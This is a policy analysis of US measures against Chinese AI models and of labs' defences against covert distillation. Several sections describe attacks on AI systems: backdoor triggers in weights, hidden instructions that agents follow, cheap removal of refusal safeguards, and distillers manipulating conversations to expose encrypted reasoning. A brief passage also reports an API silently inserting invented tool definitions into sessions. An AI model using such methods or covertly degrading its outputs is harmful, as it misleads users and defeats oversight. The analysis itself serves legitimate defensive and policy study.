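The existing Pentagon ban is section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, reads the section as covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, including DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer. It explains that the Pentagon must remove this AI from its systems and that contractors may not use it. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for scientific research among other purposes.

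Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, reads the ban more narrowly. On 29 July 2026 he described it to Commerce Secretary Lutnick as a ban on DeepSeek, and asked for it to be extended to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He was most worried about Cursor, because large defence contractors use it to write software for the Pentagon. He also thought a wider ban would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

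The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would restrict civilian agencies from using AI developed by foreign adversaries. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risks in government purchasing, would list the AI covered (Akin Gump, *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025). The government would update the list every 180 days and allow limited exemptions for research or critical functions (The Star, *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’*, 2025). A newer House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), would impose a federal procurement ban. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January.

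The effect on the wider market depends on whether a ban covers only a contractor's work for the government or everything the contractor does. Congress chose the wider version for Huawei and ZTE in section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which since 2020 has generally stopped agencies from contracting with companies that use the two firms' equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. A similar rule for AI could make Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell to the government, choose between federal contracts and Chinese models. Under a narrower ban, Microsoft could keep offering DeepSeek to commercial customers as long as nobody used it on a Pentagon project.

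### Section 1651 and derivative models

Suppliers can easily evade a list of banned models if they can adapt a listed model and rename it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a congressional commission on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. To prevent this kind of evasion, a ban has to define when a derivative still counts as the listed model.

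The Senate's defence bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), addresses restrictions on using Chinese models in section 1651, titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence". Its definition of a derivative model reportedly includes models distilled from a listed one. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June, but it had gone no further by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke. Section 1651 was still a proposal at the start of December.

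Cursor's Composer 2 contains an altered copy of a Chinese model, so any sensible definition of a derivative would include it. Anysphere made it by further training a base model from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If Kimi were on the list, a defence contractor would have to stop using Composer 2 and pick another model in Cursor. Code that Composer 2 had already written would be harder to deal with, because a ban on using a model doesn't obviously extend to software the model helped to write, and the contractor may not know which lines it wrote.

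Under the reported definition, a model that an American lab trains from scratch could count as a derivative of a Chinese model if the lab uses OpenThoughts 3 to teach it mathematics. Researchers, many of them at American universities, assembled that dataset, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated its 1.2 million worked solutions. A defence contractor could lose the right to use the lab's model even though it contains none of Alibaba's weights.

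Treating both models alike makes little sense on security grounds. A hidden behaviour in Moonshot's weights could survive Anysphere's further training, because nobody can find it by reading the weights. The American lab training on algebra solutions can read them, check the arithmetic and delete anything odd. Some of the teacher model's habits may still pass through text that looks harmless, but algebra solutions are unlikely to pass on Beijing's views on Taiwan.

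The definition would also need a minimum amount of Chinese-model output, because a lab can train on such output without ever querying a Chinese model. Suppose a lab pretrains on 15 trillion tokens of web text, and Chinese models generated one token in every 10,000. That comes to 1.5 billion tokens, more than a third of the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Without a minimum, the definition would cover this lab's model and, if derivatives of derivatives count, any model distilled from it.

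If the same rule treats any model trained on another model's answers as a derivative, then Kimi K3 is a derivative of Claude, assuming the White House is right that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. That label would not address the Pentagon's concerns about who controls a model and what its makers may have hidden in it.

### How a contractor could prove the negative

A contractor usually buys a finished product without seeing its weights or training data. To certify that no listed model contributed to the product, the contractor has to ask the vendor, who may have to ask whoever supplied the data.

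The Huawei rules offer a workable standard. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information it already has, without an outside audit. If the contractor knowingly certifies something false, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive part of the money recovered. These rules punish lying but don't establish what is in a model, so an honest contractor could easily have certified Composer 2 before the independent developer identified its base model.

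An AI bill of materials would give contractors more information about a product. It could list the product's base model, its main datasets and any models whose outputs were used to train it. Section 1652 of the Senate bill concerns such a document, and the House committees recommended one in November. False statements would be easier to punish because the vendor would have to put its claims in writing, but the document's accuracy would still depend on the vendor's honesty and record-keeping.

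Technical checks work much better for Composer 2 than for the model trained on OpenThoughts. An auditor with access to Composer 2's weights could compare them directly with Kimi's, and fine-tuning would normally leave a strong resemblance. If only text has passed between two models, the auditor needs a statistical test of descent, and a clean result never quite proves innocence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model was distilled from a listed one, and that the test misses 10 per cent of distilled models and correctly clears 98 per cent of the others. The chance that a model was distilled even though it passed is then

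$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.98}\approx 0.025$$

If the test missed half of the distilled models because the lab had paraphrased its data, the figure would rise to about 11 per cent. A contracting officer might accept either number, but a contractor could not honestly swear that the model was not derived from a Chinese model.

Under a more practical rule, vendors would declare the base model and any teacher model they deliberately used for more than a stated share of training, but not text picked up incidentally from the web. The Pentagon could also treat altered Chinese weights more strictly than a dataset it can inspect.

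### Supply-chain rules and liability for hosts

Procurement bans don't affect a startup with no government customers. The Commerce Department could go further by using its powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). These powers let it prohibit transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if it finds an unacceptable risk. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the department could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs, and gives two precedents.

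In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software. It didn't need to show that the software worked badly, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to customers' machines. The department could designate Moonshot in much the same way. In January 2025 it instead banned a category of technology in internet-connected cars whenever a company subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it. A similar rule for AI could cover certain models or certain uses, such as running a power station.

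A downloaded copy of Kimi would keep working after a ban, whereas Kaspersky's antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker. An ICTS rule would therefore mostly affect cloud companies, which are few and easy to inspect. Moonshot also has a stake in their business, because K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has total annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first.

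The order the White House considered in 2025 was milder, because it would have made hosts liable for breaches without banning the models. Customers now bear most of that risk. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer.

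Holding hosts liable for breaches could work much like a ban. Suppose a host earns $1 million a year from Kimi, and a serious breach would cost it $50 million. A 2 per cent annual chance of such a breach would wipe out the profit, and nobody can guarantee with that much confidence how a model with 2.8 trillion weights will behave. The host might drop the model. Some customers would then run it themselves, often with weaker security than a large cloud company provides. After a breach, a court would have to decide whether the model had caused it or the customer had given the model too much access. The president probably couldn't create this liability by order without tying it to federal contracts, emergency powers or a new statute.

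| Measure | Whom it binds | How the government would enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon and its contractors | Removal from systems; contract terms; waivers | Law |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | A public list, updated every 180 days | Apparently not law |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal purchasers | Purchasing rules | Apparently not law |
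| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | The Pentagon and probably its contractors | Probably the existing ban, with derivatives added | Not law |
| ICTS rule | Hosts and other businesses, depending on the rule | Commerce Department orders and fines | No rule for AI models known to be in force |
| Hosting liability | Cloud companies | Guarantees, and payment after a breach | Considered in 2025; not known to be in force |

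### The House investigation

In April 2026, the House committees on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint investigation that included Airbnb and Anysphere's use of Chinese AI models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) linked such use to distillation, citing growing concern that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models. Moolenaar said that day that the two companies' choice of "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)).

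By July the chairmen sounded more moderate. In a letter to DoorDash, they recognised that companies had practical reasons to use the models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

The committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and security executives, and met privately with agencies, industry representatives and academics. This is a good way to learn why a company chose Qwen, but three firms are too few to show how common that choice is, and the committees called the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Some of the frontier developers they consulted presumably compete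 with the Chinese labs.

The report of 20 November has five findings, which House Committee on Homeland Security and Bot Mutiny set out with the following details.

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of the use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year.
2. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
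3. Much of the Chinese labs' "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models. American firms also sell the labs training data, worth about $500 million a year by one press estimate.
4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, supports the developers with state money, and has begun to let them charge for it.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

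The second finding has the best support, because the companies' own choices are consistent with it. Downloads are a poorer measure of use, since an automated system may download the same file many times and a company may download a model only to test it. The evidence for dependence is mixed. In the headline of their press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), the committees said that China wants American companies "addicted" to its models. But DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to a single embedded model, and the company said it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had also counted a model family as deployed once the computing cost reached $5,000, a low threshold for a company of its size.

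The committees made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from (the AI bill of materials), and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would bar Chinese models from federal agencies and government contracts, apart from a few waivers, and from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. They also recommend sharing information about threats, penalising "illicit extraction" and working with allies. None of the recommendations is binding unless Congress or an agency acts on it. The committees did not recommend a general ban on private use, so Airbnb could keep using its Qwen-based assistant.

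### Distillation as a reason not to adopt

The distillation argument for restrictions is roughly that Chinese labs copied American models, which let them offer nearly the same quality for much less, and that American customers are helping them gain market share. On this argument, customers should stop using the Chinese models, or the government should prevent them from doing so.

The committees relied on the security agencies' September advisory for the first step. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling the labs' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". But the advisory's published evidence is limited. Public evidence on the second step suggests that distillation saved the labs months of work but was not their main source of progress.

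The third step is weaker for a downloaded model than for a paid API. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. The labs may still gain from a wider reputation, users' improvements and later sales, and Moonshot can earn fees from large hosts. But stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not reduce Alibaba's existing revenue, and it would return nothing to Anthropic unless Airbnb became its customer.

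The committees' figure for data sales also complicates their third finding. On generous assumptions, MiniMax's alleged campaign against Claude cost about $5 million, while the reported legal trade in training data is worth about a hundred times as much each year. The comparison doesn't measure how much the labs learned from each source, because human work costs far more per token than a model's answers. But it shows that the labs have another large source of American help, which a ban on using Chinese models would not affect.

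The committees' and Cotton's positions make more sense as responses to the security risks than to distillation. The committees would bar all Chinese-developed models from federal work, whereas a restriction aimed at distillation should cover only models built through it. Cotton argued for a contractor ban without mentioning distillation.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "a clear abuse" to use national security laws to protect a company's intellectual property. It recommends that the company go instead to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That advice probably wouldn't help Anthropic much, because a downloaded model is digital data. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles and not digital data sent over a network.

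### Security arguments that do not depend on distillation

A developer could train a model to write deliberately flawed code when it sees a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Such a backdoor could be in a model distilled from Claude or in one trained entirely on Chinese data. Cotton warned that auditing offers only limited assurance against backdoors. He is right, because a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never trigger the behaviour. But none of the evidence he or the committees cited identifies a deliberate backdoor in a published Chinese model.

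There is better evidence of ordinary weaknesses. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the security firm CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive topics made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities (a rate of 20 per cent, for example, would rise to as much as 30). This could be an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage, but the customer gets bad code either way. CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Attackers can hide such instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads. Both results are good reasons to keep the tested models away from sensitive work, though they don't show that every Chinese model has the same faults.

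Censorship in Chinese models is also well documented. A model running on an American server can still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact, and government testers have found that each new Chinese model follows Beijing's positions more closely. This is a serious fault in a search engine or a history tutor, but matters much less in a system that summarises customer complaints. According to IANS, the committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces a different risk, that of sending users' data to China.

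Cyber misuse is perhaps the most urgent concern and the one that restrictions on American users would do least to address. The committees reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The committees also cited breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies such as DoorDash from using Chinese models wouldn't have stopped that attacker. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards from American open-weight models by retraining them.

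### What a wider ban would run into

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which supports restrictions, concedes that a ban cannot recall K3's weights once people have downloaded them. The Commerce Department could order Hugging Face to delete K3's page and Amazon to stop hosting the model, and most large companies would comply. A developer with a copy on a private server would be much harder to find, particularly if she had renamed it. A ban would therefore remove Chinese models from places where the government can see them, while some hidden use would continue.

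A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also raise a First Amendment question. Americans can claim the amendment's protection, though foreign labs abroad generally can't. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it. Federal appeals courts have since treated computer code as speech, though in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one allowed the government to restrict code because of what the code did. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A judge might see them as a published work, a machine, or a mix of the two.

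The government's stated reason for a ban would matter a great deal in court. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale or closure in January 2025, it relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reason hardly applies to model weights running on an American server. A ban aimed at Chinese propaganda would restrict speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. Evidence of backdoors or insecure code would give the government a stronger case. Because ICTS rules rest on IEEPA, a challenger could also raise that law's exception for informational materials. A procurement ban avoids most of these problems because the government can choose what it buys.

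Restrictions would deprive researchers and startups of useful tools. Much of the published work on distillation uses Qwen, because anyone can inspect and retrain it, and a study that switches models is harder to compare with earlier ones. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in in July after American models refused to help. A startup that had built its product on Kimi might have to retrain and retest the product on a weaker base model, or pay more for a closed one.

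The committees' ranking shows how few good American replacements there are. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said the report mattered because it explained the risks of not competing seriously in the market for cheap open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). A ban might create demand for American models, as Cotton hopes, but companies would need other models to use while developers built them.

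### Testing every model alike

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass tests for cyberattack ability, help with biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Regulators could later withdraw a model if they found a new danger. An industry body supervised by the government could run the tests, or CAISI could oversee private auditors. China already screens AI models, including foreign ones, before they reach its public, which the article cites in response to the objection that Chinese labs would refuse to comply.

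A regulator could remove a failed closed model from the market, but a failed open model would be hard to withdraw because copies would remain on people's computers. A Chinese lab could also publish its weights abroad without waiting for the result, while an American developer would have to wait. The rule could still stop hosts from selling access to a failed model, which would cover much of that model's business use.

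The tests would also have to specify whether a model's safeguards are left on or removed. Zhipu's model might refuse most dangerous requests with its safeguards on, but it would probably fail if examiners first spent $4,400 removing them. A strong American open-weight model might fail under the same conditions. Testing with safeguards removed is more realistic for open-weight models, since anyone can modify their weights. If that standard applied equally to models from every country, it would be harder for open models to meet than for closed ones.

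*Test, Standardize, Restrict* agrees that testing should come first but expects a different outcome. It would expand the standards to test for backdoors, vulnerability to hidden instructions and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and says that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. Commerce could then use the results to justify ICTS restrictions. Critics could fairly call the ideological test a disguised ban, and it would be the test most open to a First Amendment challenge. The security tests are easier to defend because American models can fail them too.

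The government can test Chinese models before policymakers agree on restrictions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust programme at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the Commerce Department held the results for months. By contrast, the results of the British and American test of K3 came out before Moonshot released the weights, so a hospital or bank could read them before deciding whether to download the model.

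## How AI companies defend their models, and what that costs

American labs can make covert distillation harder without waiting for Congress or the Treasury. If they could stop it entirely, the government would have little reason to restrict Chinese models over distillation, though it might still have concerns about backdoors or censorship. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to this view in July when he told reporters that the public could reasonably care about distillation, but that "in terms of solving it, ultimately, there is a technical question" (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). Just Security, which favours sanctions, doubts that private defences alone are enough.

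The early evidence supported Just Security's argument. Anthropic published a first list of defences in February. But *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July by operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba, over nine times the combined total the company had reported for three labs in February. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced stronger measures, and both reported steep falls in how much reasoning outsiders could extract.

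### Checking who the customer is

In February Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often used to open accounts. By September it could also demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country such as China. Anthropic bans accounts that don't provide this proof.

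These checks work best against fake customers, because a reseller with thousands of accounts would need thousands of convincing identities. They work less well when the account belongs to a real company. Anthropic found resellers using API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and it says MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. A lab would have to investigate who owns its business customers, as banks do, to catch a shell company. That would be slow and expensive, and a start-up that wanted to try a model for an afternoon might go elsewhere.

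### Detecting coordinated extraction

If a distiller has a convincing identity, a lab can still look for signs of distillation in its queries. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Honest customers do some of these things too. For example, a bank choosing between two chatbots will score their answers. The labs therefore also look at how many queries accounts send and whether the accounts are coordinated.

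Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all at once. OpenAI bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). This is a weak source because it is a machine-written news brief.

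Some of the alleged campaigns are also harder to recognise than those of February. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Because customers wrote those requests to solve real problems, they would lack the repetitive wording that helped identify earlier campaigns.

Any detector will sometimes flag an innocent customer. Anthropic's classifiers, the models that sort suspicious requests from ordinary ones, have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Suppose the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and applied to a million legitimate accounts:

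$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.001=1{,}000$$

The detector would wrongly flag a thousand customers. The share of its alarms that were false would depend on the number of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported 24,000 in February. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them would flag 21,600, and only about 4 per cent of all flagged accounts would be innocent. If the defences worked and only 1,000 fraudulent accounts remained, the same detector would flag 900 of them and the same 1,000 innocent accounts, so more than half of its alarms would be false. A lab that drives distillers away therefore needs more human review before it bans anyone.

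The picture changes if 0.1 per cent is a share of requests. A developer who sent 1,000 requests would then have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors were independent:

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

The errors would probably mostly affect people whose work resembles distillation, such as researchers who test models with thousands of similar questions. One blocked request is a small nuisance, though Radar Digital reports that Anthropic may charge for it even when the customer gets no answer. Losing an account that a product depends on would be far worse.

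### Hiding the reasoning

The labs protect reasoning traces more carefully than ordinary answers. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that students given its exact traces did better than those given summaries. This finding supports the common practice of showing users only a summary.

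Hiding a model's reasoning completely is difficult because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software cannot read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue.

Distillers manipulated conversations until the model revealed what the encrypted block contained, so they did not have to break the encryption. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described something similar in a campaign that began in early July, and said the operators had not broken its encryption or accessed stored conversations.

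Anthropic's main response is a rule it calls preserved thinking, which it introduced with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if a customer sends back a thinking block with instructions, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. Customers can instead choose to have the block discarded, and Claude then continues without seeing that part of its reasoning.

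Anthropic also restricts the transfer of sessions or reasoning from an advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards, because a distiller might otherwise use an old Claude to expose the reasoning of a new one. On several recent models, a thinking block works only for the account that created it and accounts linked to that account, so a distiller who is banned can't easily move collected transcripts to a new account.

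OpenAI has taken a similar approach. According to O’Shei, OpenAI's API drops the later reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and classifiers check the text a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

These rules also inconvenience developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. A coding agent that works for hours eventually accumulates more text than the model can take in, so many developers' software replaces the oldest messages with a summary. Under preserved thinking, that edit can cause an error. Anthropic offers tools for summarising old messages and changing an agent's tools midway, but both are in beta. It warns that discarding thinking blocks can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for. However, an unedited conversation lets the API reuse more of its earlier work, which makes replies faster and cheaper.

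Anthropic phased the rule in. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of its smaller models, preserved thinking covers only API accounts opened since 31 August, because new accounts had the highest concentration of abuse. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers everyone.

O'Shei objects to the whole trend. He argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise autonomous agents, because a trace often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. He accepts that traces aren't always reliable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) points out that summaries have problems too, since they can introduce false statements or obscure an important step. The labs could show full traces to vetted customers, but they would then have to rely on identity checks to protect their most valuable data.

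### What the reported figures mean

On 12 October Anthropic announced that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presents this as early evidence. The percentage is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

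This measures what distillers took, which can fall for several reasons. The count would drop as much if a lab switched to Gemini as if Anthropic blocked it. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it does not detect. The range is wide, and a distiller left with a tenth of what it used to extract is much better off than one left with a hundredth.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026; O'Shei). DoNews adds that the success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, in tests with six attacking models. Because OpenAI ran the attacks itself, these drops can't be due to distillers changing their plans.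 But the tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought of, and it credits its defence to a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement (OpenAI, *Combatting adversarial distillation*), so the success rates alone don't show how a whole campaign would fare.

Even a 99 per cent cut might leave a very large campaign with useful data. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's text, they would total 302 billion tokens. A 90 per cent cut would leave about 30 billion, and a 99 per cent cut about 3 billion. DeepSeek needed only around 4 billion tokens to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

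On the same assumption about length, MiniMax's smaller campaign, an alleged 13 million exchanges in February, would have cost about $390,000 in output tokens. If the same spending now bought a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning, MiniMax would have to pay between $3.9 million and $39 million for the same amount. The lower figure is still cheap, but the higher one is more than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates the company spends on computing for research and development. At that price, paying human experts might look more attractive. The defences may therefore go some way towards making distillation expensive, which is what supporters of sanctions want.

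### Answers that teach badly

A lab that wants to keep showing its reasoning could instead alter the traces, so that they still help a reader but make poor training data. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R)>\delta$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le\epsilon$$

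Acc is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. $S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the teacher's original traces, and $S_R$ is the same student trained on rewritten ones. $T$ is the teacher with its normal responses, and $T_R$ is the teacher with its responses rewritten. The first condition requires rewriting to lower the student's accuracy by more than a set margin, $\delta$. The second allows it to lower the teacher's accuracy by no more than a small margin, $\epsilon$.

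Suppose a lab sets $\delta$ at 20 percentage points and $\epsilon$ at 2. A rewrite that lowered the student's score from 60 to 35 per cent and the teacher's from 90 to 89 would pass. One that lowered the student's score to 20 per cent but the teacher's to 80 would fail, because paying customers would get noticeably worse answers.

In the simplest version, Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite each finished trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. In a more elaborate version, another model proposed many different instructions for the rewriting. The researchers trained trial students on the rewritten traces and scored each instruction by how much accuracy those students lost. The best rewriting reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, and the teacher did as well as before or better. Stronger students lost more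 than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning more thoroughly.

An earlier method, antidistillation sampling, offers a much worse trade-off. As the teacher model writes, the method favours tokens that should make a student trained on them worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduces the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20 per cent, at settings where the teacher still solves at least 70 per cent of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost that much accuracy.

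Libon and colleagues then tested how much that result depended on assumptions about the attacker. They used the original models (a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-3.2-3B as the student) and 5,231 problems. The original evaluation assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. Small, realistic changes to that assumption reversed the conclusion about whether the defence worked. They say that tests of other methods, including Ma and colleagues' rewriting, make the same assumption, so the 61.3 per cent may also be optimistic. They warn that a defence that only appears to work could do more harm than none, because companies and policymakers would rely on it and neglect better ones.

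Readers can also notice the alterations. Hartman and colleagues quote the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" from a trace damaged by antidistillation sampling. Customers would lose confidence in a model that wrote like this, and a distiller would know something was wrong with the data.

Their own method deletes a few influential sentences, mostly remarks about planning or checking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", that steer the reasoning without adding facts. To test whether students learn from such sentences, the researchers compared the five sentences in each trace that most influenced the teacher with the five that most influenced a student. On a scale from 0 (no sentences in common) to 1 (all five), the overlap rose modestly after distillation, from 0.33 to 0.41 on MATH problems and from 0.23 to 0.31 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Still, deleting the sentences consistently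 hindered four student models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters, without changing the teachers' final answers.

Kimi K3 is far larger than those students, and its makers could train it on much more than one teacher's traces. Results also vary with the task, as Hartman and colleagues note, citing Jiang (2026). Jiang's *DistillGuard* compares nine defence configurations, with one Qwen model as teacher and a smaller one as student. Altering traces would not help where a provider already hides them, and rewriting every trace with a second model would add cost and delay.

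Companies have begun to use some of these ideas anyway. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which showed the API silently adding invented tool definitions to some sessions, so that anyone training on transcripts of those sessions would be training partly on false data. Anthropic had said in February that it wanted countermeasures that would not worsen the service for legitimate customers, but customers can't easily check whether the service has worsened when the company keeps its countermeasures secret.

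### The least protected provider

A distiller can take its queries to another company. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then turned, it says, to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's account is one-sided and does not name the other lab, but the behaviour it describes is unsurprising. If several models are good enough to distil, a 99 per cent cut at one company may only raise the traffic at the others.

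Providers cannot use API controls to protect transcripts that third parties already hold. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from outside vendors, who had collected them through intermediary apps and routing services. Stronger defences make only new transcripts less revealing.

Sharing information would help with the first problem. If Google knew which payment details and network addresses a reseller had used at Anthropic, it could refuse the reseller's next accounts before they sent any queries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to exchange information on preventing distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. They share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they all belong to.

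American antitrust law restricts what direct competitors may agree among themselves, which has made the companies cautious about sharing information on distillation. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reported in the spring that the companies were sharing little because they didn't know what existing guidance allowed. It argued that exchanging narrow security data would probably be lawful, since courts would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. But that judgement depends on the details of each case, and company lawyers tend to avoid the risk.

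In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and a year later Congress protected such sharing by law. An article in Just Security recommends doing the same for sharing information about distillation. Its contributor's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, had asked the two agencies for a statement. Huizenga's bill would add a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report attacks to the government, and would require officials to publish best practices.

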